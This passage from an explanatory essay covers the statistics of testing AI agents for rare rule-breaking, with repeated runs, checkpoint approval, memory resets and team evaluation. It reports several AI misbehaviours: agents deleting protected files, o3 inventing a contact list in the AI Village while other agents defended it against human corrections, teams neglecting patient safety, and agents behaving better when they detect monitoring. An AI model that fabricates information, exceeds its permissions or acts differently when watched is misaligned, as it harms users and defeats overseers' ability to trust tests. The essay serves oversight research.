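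A rule such as "five runs" can't be right for every comparison. It concerns scores on scientific tasks, and risk-taking or rule-following may be considerably more or less repeatable than those scores. Every run of a given model used the same weights, so these figures can't be used to decide how many training runs to test.

Measuring refusals takes fewer repeats if the evaluator only wants to know what a model usually does. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per request at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and ten when combining temperatures.

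Those numbers are too small for finding occasional failures. A model that complies with a harmful request 10% of the time usually refuses it, so an evaluator who samples only a few responses will probably record that the model refuses. Yet someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without once deleting a protected file. Its true deletion rate could still be above zero, but a rate of 0.3% or more would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The general formula for the 95% upper limit after *N* clean runs is:

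upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

For large *N*, this is close to 3 / *N*. A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring for a widely used agent, since it allows up to 3,000 deletions in a million runs.

The limit applies only to the tested checkpoint under the tested conditions. If the 1,000 runs were ten tasks repeated 100 times each, they would be good evidence about those tasks but weak evidence about others. Finding no deletions in ten randomly drawn tasks is compatible with up to 26% of similar tasks triggering them.

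A clean record for one checkpoint is even weaker evidence about other models trained with the same recipe, because the formula then has to count training runs instead of episodes. The upper limit on the share of training runs that produce a file-deleting model is 95% with one clean checkpoint and still 45% with five. Choi and colleagues list how many clean training runs stricter claims require: 22 to show with 90% confidence that no more than 10% of training runs fail, 59 for 5% at 95% confidence, and 459 for 1% at 99% confidence.

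An average over training runs can hide failures in some of them. An average breach rate of 2% over 20 checkpoints could mean that every checkpoint breaks the rule in 2% of evaluation runs, or that 19 never break it and one breaks it in 40%. Choi and colleagues found a pattern like the second when they trained models to detect false answers, using each of 36 recipes for 59 training runs. They counted a training run as a failure if the model's accuracy was below 0.70. One recipe averaged 0.884, but 12 of its 59 models failed, several of them performing hardly better than chance. Of the 27 recipes that averaged above 0.70, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their training runs.

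These were losses of ability in narrow classifiers, and nobody knows whether dispositions such as rule-following fail in the same all-or-nothing way. They might, which is a good reason to publish every checkpoint's score along with the average.

### Models too expensive to train twice

Few developers could afford to pretrain a leading model five times just to estimate V_train, and outside evaluators can't do it. This is a sound objection to requiring repeated training for the largest models, but it doesn't apply to every model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports pretraining two models, one of them with 8 billion weights, three times each on a trillion tokens to check whether differences between recipes for low-precision arithmetic were larger than chance would produce. Post-training is usually much cheaper to repeat than pretraining.

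Where full repeats are out of reach, three substitutes each provide part of the answer:

| Substitute | Variation it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained several times with a similar recipe | Chance in pretraining and post-training | Any change in V_train with size, and behaviour that small models are not capable of |
| Several post-training seeds on one pretrained model | Chance in post-training | Chance in pretraining |
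| Nearby checkpoints of one training run | Fluctuations late in training | Everything the checkpoints inherit from that training run |

Small models are the only substitute that includes random variation from pretraining. But a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to carry out a long task with tools, in which case it can't be used to measure how much models from different training runs would differ in the risks they take during such a task.

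For large models, varying the post-training seed is more practical than repeating pretraining. In the twin study, the error in a recipe's average refusal rate was 2.93 points with four post-training seeds on one pretrained model, and 2.43 points with two pretrained models and one seed each. Even with unlimited post-training seeds on one pretrained model, the error would have been about 2.7 points. But that post-training included no reinforcement learning. For agents with long and complicated post-training, post-training could account for a larger share of the variation, in which case varying only its seed would miss less.

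Nearby checkpoints take the least compute to obtain, but they are also the easiest option to misuse. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts checkpoints of one training run as repeated measurements of that run. Someone who counted five of them as five training runs would wrongly divide V_train by five, because adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't reduce the variance between runs.

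A developer with only one checkpoint can still report an error for the recipe by using V_train from smaller models and stating that assumption. In the first example, the developer would report an error of 0.2 points for the released checkpoint after 10,000 episodes, and about 3 points for the recipe if V_train is 9. The developer could instead limit the claim to the released checkpoint, which is all that a company deploying it needs.

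### A protocol for a fixed budget

1. Write down the claim before testing, including which checkpoints, tasks, prompts and harnesses it covers. Decide how to count refusals, crashes and runs that hit the time limit.
2. Run a small pilot to estimate the variances. For example, 20 tasks in two harnesses with three repeats take 120 episodes per checkpoint. Small pilots often underestimate a variance by chance, and Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence limit on it greatly reduced the risk of ending up with too few training runs.
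3. If the claim covers a recipe, pay for more training runs first, since nothing else reduces V_train / *S*. For agents with lasting memory, a claim about agents with different histories needs several separate histories in the same way.
4. Divide the remaining episodes among harnesses and tasks, adding to whichever term in the error formula is largest. A claim about one product in one harness needs no other harnesses.
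5. Repeat each combination at least twice, so that the analysis can separate noise from interactions. Use more repeats when the behaviour is rare or when the claim concerns individual tasks.
6. Calculate the interval from the units the claim generalises over. With only three checkpoints, a 95% interval for a recipe extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, instead of the usual 2, because three checkpoints give a poor estimate of V_train.

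A claim that two methods behave equally well needs its own plan, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two training runs each. The aim was to show that the methods' scores on a detection task, which range from 0 to 1, were within 0.01 of each other. With so few runs, the chance of showing this was about 3%. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

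The report should give the number of checkpoints, tasks, harnesses and repeats, the variance at each level, and the score of every checkpoint, including any that the developer discarded. It should also state how many episodes started, finished and failed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a "harness card" that records the harness's configuration and recommends testing at least two models in at least two harnesses before attributing a difference to either.

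A safety report that found no failures could say: "We tested one checkpoint. It deleted no protected files in 1,000 runs, each on a different randomly chosen task, in one harness at a temperature of 1. The 95% upper confidence limit on the deletion rate for similar tasks under these settings is 0.3%."

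## What stable differences mean for oversight

When an agent breaks a rule, its overseers need to know whether that agent is more likely than others to break it again. Two populations of agents can differ in this respect even if their average rate of rule-breaking is the same. In population A, every agent breaks the rule in 1% of its runs. In population B, one agent in fifty breaks the rule in half of its runs, and the rest never break it.

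If a company runs 1,000 agents from either population once each, it should expect about ten breaches. One run per agent therefore can't show which population the company has, but a second run can:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches in the first round | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a breach after one breach | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of a breach after one clean run | 1% | 0.5% |
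| Repeatability (R) on the observed scale | 0 | 0.49 |

In B, the variance among agents is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049 and the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so R is 0.49.

The company can tell A from B by rerunning only the ten agents that broke the rule, rather than all 1,000. The chance that at least two of them break it again is 99% in B and 0.4% in A. Each agent should keep its memory and persona for the rerun, since either could be the cause, but it should get a new task. If the task were reused and happened to be unusually tempting, it could make any agent break the rule twice, and population A would look like B.

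### Records, monitoring and replacement

In B, a record of each agent's breaches is useful. If the company monitored only the ten agents that broke the rule in the first round, it would catch half of the second round's breaches. Replacing each agent after its first breach would help even more. About 20 of the 1,000 agents are faulty and replacements are rarely faulty, so the company would see only about 20 breaches in total. Without replacement, it would see about 1,000 over 100 rounds.

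In A, neither measure helps. The ten agents that broke the rule would account for only 1% of the next round's breaches, and their replacements would break it just as often.

Most real populations probably lie between these extremes. If *p* is the average breach rate, two formulas show how much one earlier run reveals about an agent:

chance of a breach after one breach = *p* + *R*(1 − *p*)

chance of a breach after one clean run = *p*(1 − *R*)

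With *p* at 1% and *R* at 0.05, an agent that has broken the rule once has a 6% chance of breaking it on the next run, six times the average. Even a low repeatability can therefore make records useful for deciding which agents to check first. But replacing the ten rule-breakers would hardly lower the overall rate, because an agent with one clean run still has a 0.95% chance of breaking the rule on the next.

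Where agents hardly differ, the remedy is to change the model, the task or the environment. If agents delete a protected file because they are short of disk space, the company could provide more space or remove their permission to delete the file. Records should then be organised by cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022 and labels the mechanism and outcome of each. Such a catalogue can show that one kind of failure recurs across many systems, but not whether one agent fails more often than another, because that requires a count of each agent's clean runs as well as its breaches.

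Records of individual agents also require a way to tell the agents apart. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends lasting identifiers for individual instances, so that investigators can attribute actions even among otherwise identical agents. But many instances can run on copies of the same weights, and an agent without lasting memory has nothing stable to attach an identity to (*AI Identity*, 2026). A record of such an agent can still establish which run caused damage and who authorised it, but it can't help predict the next run, because fresh copies are interchangeable.

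### Faults that every copy shares

A fault in the weights affects every copy of a model. If the individuals in population B are separately trained models, and the company deploys 1,000 copies of one of them, the expected number of breaches is still ten per round. But there is a 98% chance that no copy will ever break the rule, and a 2% chance that the company has chosen a faulty model and will see about 500 breaches in every round.

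If the model is faulty, replacing one copy with another does not fix the fault, and the company has to withdraw the model, retrain it or restrict what it can do. Some faults may also depend on a particular input, so a single message that reached every copy could trigger the fault throughout the company on the same day.

Copies of an agent are poor reviewers of one another's work. If an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks and a reviewer independently misses 10% of errors, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots, that share could approach 10%.

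Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Resetting memory and persona

If the fault is in an agent's notes or persona file, the company can keep the model and reset the agent. Deleting the faulty note may not be enough, because the error can return, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent stores a mistaken rule, follows it in later tasks and keeps records of what it did. If the rule is then deleted, the agent may derive it again the next time it draws lessons from those records.

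Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. They also compared agents that stored only records of past runs with agents that stored rules as well. On a set of simulated science tasks, adding rules cut the success rate of Llama 4 Scout from 20.0% to 7.2% but raised that of Gemma 4 31B from 51.7% to 56.3%. These figures measure task success, not how often a forbidden behaviour would return.

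*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that a fault in an agent's memory can also survive in its files, so a reset has to cover all of the agent's persistent state. Restoring a complete saved state from before the fault appeared is safer than trying to find and delete each trace of it. The company should then test the agent again. A faulty agent from population B would have a 0.1% chance of completing ten runs without a breach, so ten clean runs would be good evidence that the reset had worked.

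Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. A Claude Sonnet agent then created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the list, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. These corrections failed because the agents' memories and the shared file preserved the false belief.

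The organisers eventually banned o3 after it had spread false information for months. That kind of response works in population B, but the case doesn't show where the fault lay. If it was in o3's memory, a reset might have been enough, but if it was in the weights, a fresh copy of o3 would probably have invented things too.

### Approving a checkpoint and its configuration

Some faults arise by chance during training, so a new version of a model can lose a fault that the previous version had or gain one that it lacked. If one training run in fifty produces a faulty model, the next version, trained separately with the same recipe, has a 2% chance of being faulty even if the current version tested clean. Approval should therefore apply to the exact checkpoint that evaluators tested, not to a product name or a recipe.

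An approval should cover the configuration as well as the weights, because prompts, tools and harnesses can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. It could list the version of the weights, the system prompt and persona files, the harness, the tools and permissions, the sampling settings and the initial contents of memory.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises model developers to announce significant changes, such as further training. It advises companies that deploy agents to renew an agent's credentials when the agent or its model changes, and to treat approval as a continuing process. But a credential only confirms which agent is acting and, as *AI Identity* notes, can't guarantee what the agent will do, so a renewal should include tests of behaviour.

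Repeating every test after every small edit would be impractical. Evaluators could instead run the full set for new weights and a shorter set for changes to prompts or tools. Lasting memory is harder to handle because it may change in every session, so an approval of its exact contents would be out of date almost immediately. Evaluators could approve the initial memory and a rule for what the agent may add to it, then test copies of the deployed agent at regular intervals.

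### Checking an agent against a declared profile

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* proposes checking a deployed agent against an explicit description of how it should behave. The description scores the agent from 1 to 7 on five scales:

- collaborative or authoritative
- safety or efficiency
- exploratory or grounded
- verbose or concise
- adaptive or consistent

Fifteen prompts cover six kinds of situation, including emotional support, ethical judgement and decision-making. Evaluators check whether agents with different descriptions behave differently, whether each agent's character persists across situations, and whether its behaviour has drifted from its description. An agent can pass without behaving identically everywhere. A warm agent should respond differently to a grieving user than to someone planning a trip, just as an individual's behaviour changes with the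 situation along its reaction norm.

One incident shows why such checks might be needed. After the researchers moved an archive-search assistant they had built to new development software, three of its six personas had been replaced with others, apparently written by an AI assistant in that software.

The researchers suggest that a behavioural test should reveal even an unnoticed substitution. That may be optimistic, since their sceptical and earnest characters gave much the same core advice. Comparing the deployed persona files with the approved ones would be simpler and more reliable. Behavioural tests are more useful when the files are unchanged but the behaviour may have changed.

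The evidence for the method is still preliminary, because each character answered each prompt only once and all in one long conversation. Repeated runs make it possible to detect smaller drift. If an agent's score on one scale has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, comparing one run before an update with one run after it can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 2.2 points. With ten runs before and ten after, the limit falls to about 0.7 points.

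### Deliberate differences in robot swarms

Differences between agents can also be useful if designers choose them. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes giving the robots in a swarm different temperaments. Each robot would have a setting from 0 to 1 on scales such as boldness, exploration and sociability. The designer would choose how these settings vary across the swarm instead of looking for a single best setting for all the robots.

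Hunt suggests inspecting a damaged nuclear site with mostly cautious robots and a few bold ones. Software would keep the cautious robots out of areas above a certain radiation level and set a higher limit for the bold ones. A robot's temperament also depends partly on its body, since an armoured robot can take risks that would destroy a fragile one. Operators can reset the software limits during a mission, but they can't change the robot's body.

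Hunt argues that a readable setting, such as "boldness = 0.2", would help operators predict and adjust a robot's behaviour even if they couldn't understand its controller. They also wouldn't have to discover which agents are risky, as overseers of population B do.

A setting is informative only to the extent that it affects behaviour. A hard limit on radiation constrains a robot directly, whereas a description in a language model's prompt may mainly change how the model describes itself, as it did in *The Personality Illusion*. Operators would therefore need to measure what a robot does at each setting before relying on that setting.

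Hunt reports no new experiment and draws on scattered earlier studies, mostly of one trait at a time. In one simulation of robot patrols, a swarm with a single exploratory robot and an attentive majority outperformed uniform swarms when the robots shared what they found. Variety in temperament does not protect against a fault in weights that all the robots share.

### Groups as individuals

A group can have a disposition of its own, which overseers may miss if they test its members separately. Clark, Waples and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 72 guppies into 18 groups of four and tested each group in a maze on four consecutive days (*Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making*). The groups differed consistently, with repeatability of 0.68 for swimming speed, 0.71 for how closely the fish stayed together, 0.74 for exploration and 0.78 for following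 other fish.

These values are well above the average of 0.37 for animal behaviour. Averaging four fish wouldn't explain the difference, because if the fish behaved independently, it would divide the variance among fish and the variance within each fish by four, leaving repeatability unchanged. Interactions within the groups may have strengthened the differences, but so may the short interval between tests and housing each group in its own net. Clark and colleagues didn't track individual fish between days, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

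The best evidence that groups of AI agents need separate testing comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five Claude models the same two software tasks, either as a single agent or as a team of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other was to build one that recommends news articles. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no program could fully meet both.

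The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. With about 30 runs of each arrangement, the teams usually scored lower than single agents:

| Model | Team's score minus single agent's: sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
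| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. An overseer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap. That percentage may be too high, because the language model that labelled the behaviours already had information about how safe each final program was. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

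Replacing one team member with another copy of the same model wouldn't solve a problem like this, which comes from how the team divides its work. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a shared safety document. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points, while a single agent scored 24 points higher than an ordinary team. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help.

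The guppy groups seemed to have lasting characters, but these results don't show that individual teams of agents do, because they only compare ways of organising agents. Teams of fresh copies with identical instructions are as interchangeable as single copies. To look for team dispositions, researchers would have to test several teams repeatedly while each kept its own memories and files. The evidence is already strong enough, though, to justify testing the whole team for approval in the arrangement the company will use.

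### Old labels, hidden behaviour and rare failures

A record of an agent's behaviour can become outdated. An agent that broke rules in March may have different weights or memories by June, and a label such as "unsafe" could keep it out of use for no good reason. An outdated "safe" label could do more damage. Each record should therefore give the date, the configuration, the number of runs and the number of breaches, and it should expire when something important changes.

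Retesting can also correct an old label fairly quickly if the fault was frequent. If a reset has a 50% chance of curing a faulty agent from population B, five clean runs after the reset reduce the probability that the fault remains to 3%.

Agents may also behave differently when they detect monitoring. If the faulty agents in B broke the rule only in ordinary work and never in an obvious test, the company would find ten breaches in its logs, rerun those ten agents in a test and see no further breaches. It would probably conclude, wrongly, that it had population A and that records of individual agents were useless.

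Agents may behave better when they know they are being monitored. The characters in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* often remarked that they were being tested, and one sceptical character asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". A company could avoid an obvious test by comparing agents' records across ordinary tasks, although an agent might still recognise the monitoring. If visible monitoring does improve behaviour, it is a useful safeguard while it continues, but good behaviour under it is weak evidence about unmonitored work.

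Even a perfectly stable average can hide rare failures. An agent that scores 90 out of 100 for safety in every run has almost the same average as one that scores 91 in 99% of runs and zero in the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues partly addressed this by also reporting the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of runs fall below. Their combined remedy improved that score too. But with 30 runs, the 10th percentile depends on roughly the three worst, and a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would be absent from 74% of samples of that size.

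Ruling out much rarer failures takes thousands of runs, so overseers also need safeguards that don't depend on an agent's disposition, such as backups and narrow permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic checks for minor, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. That review should include agents with clean records, because in population B about one in a hundred agents with a clean first run is faulty.
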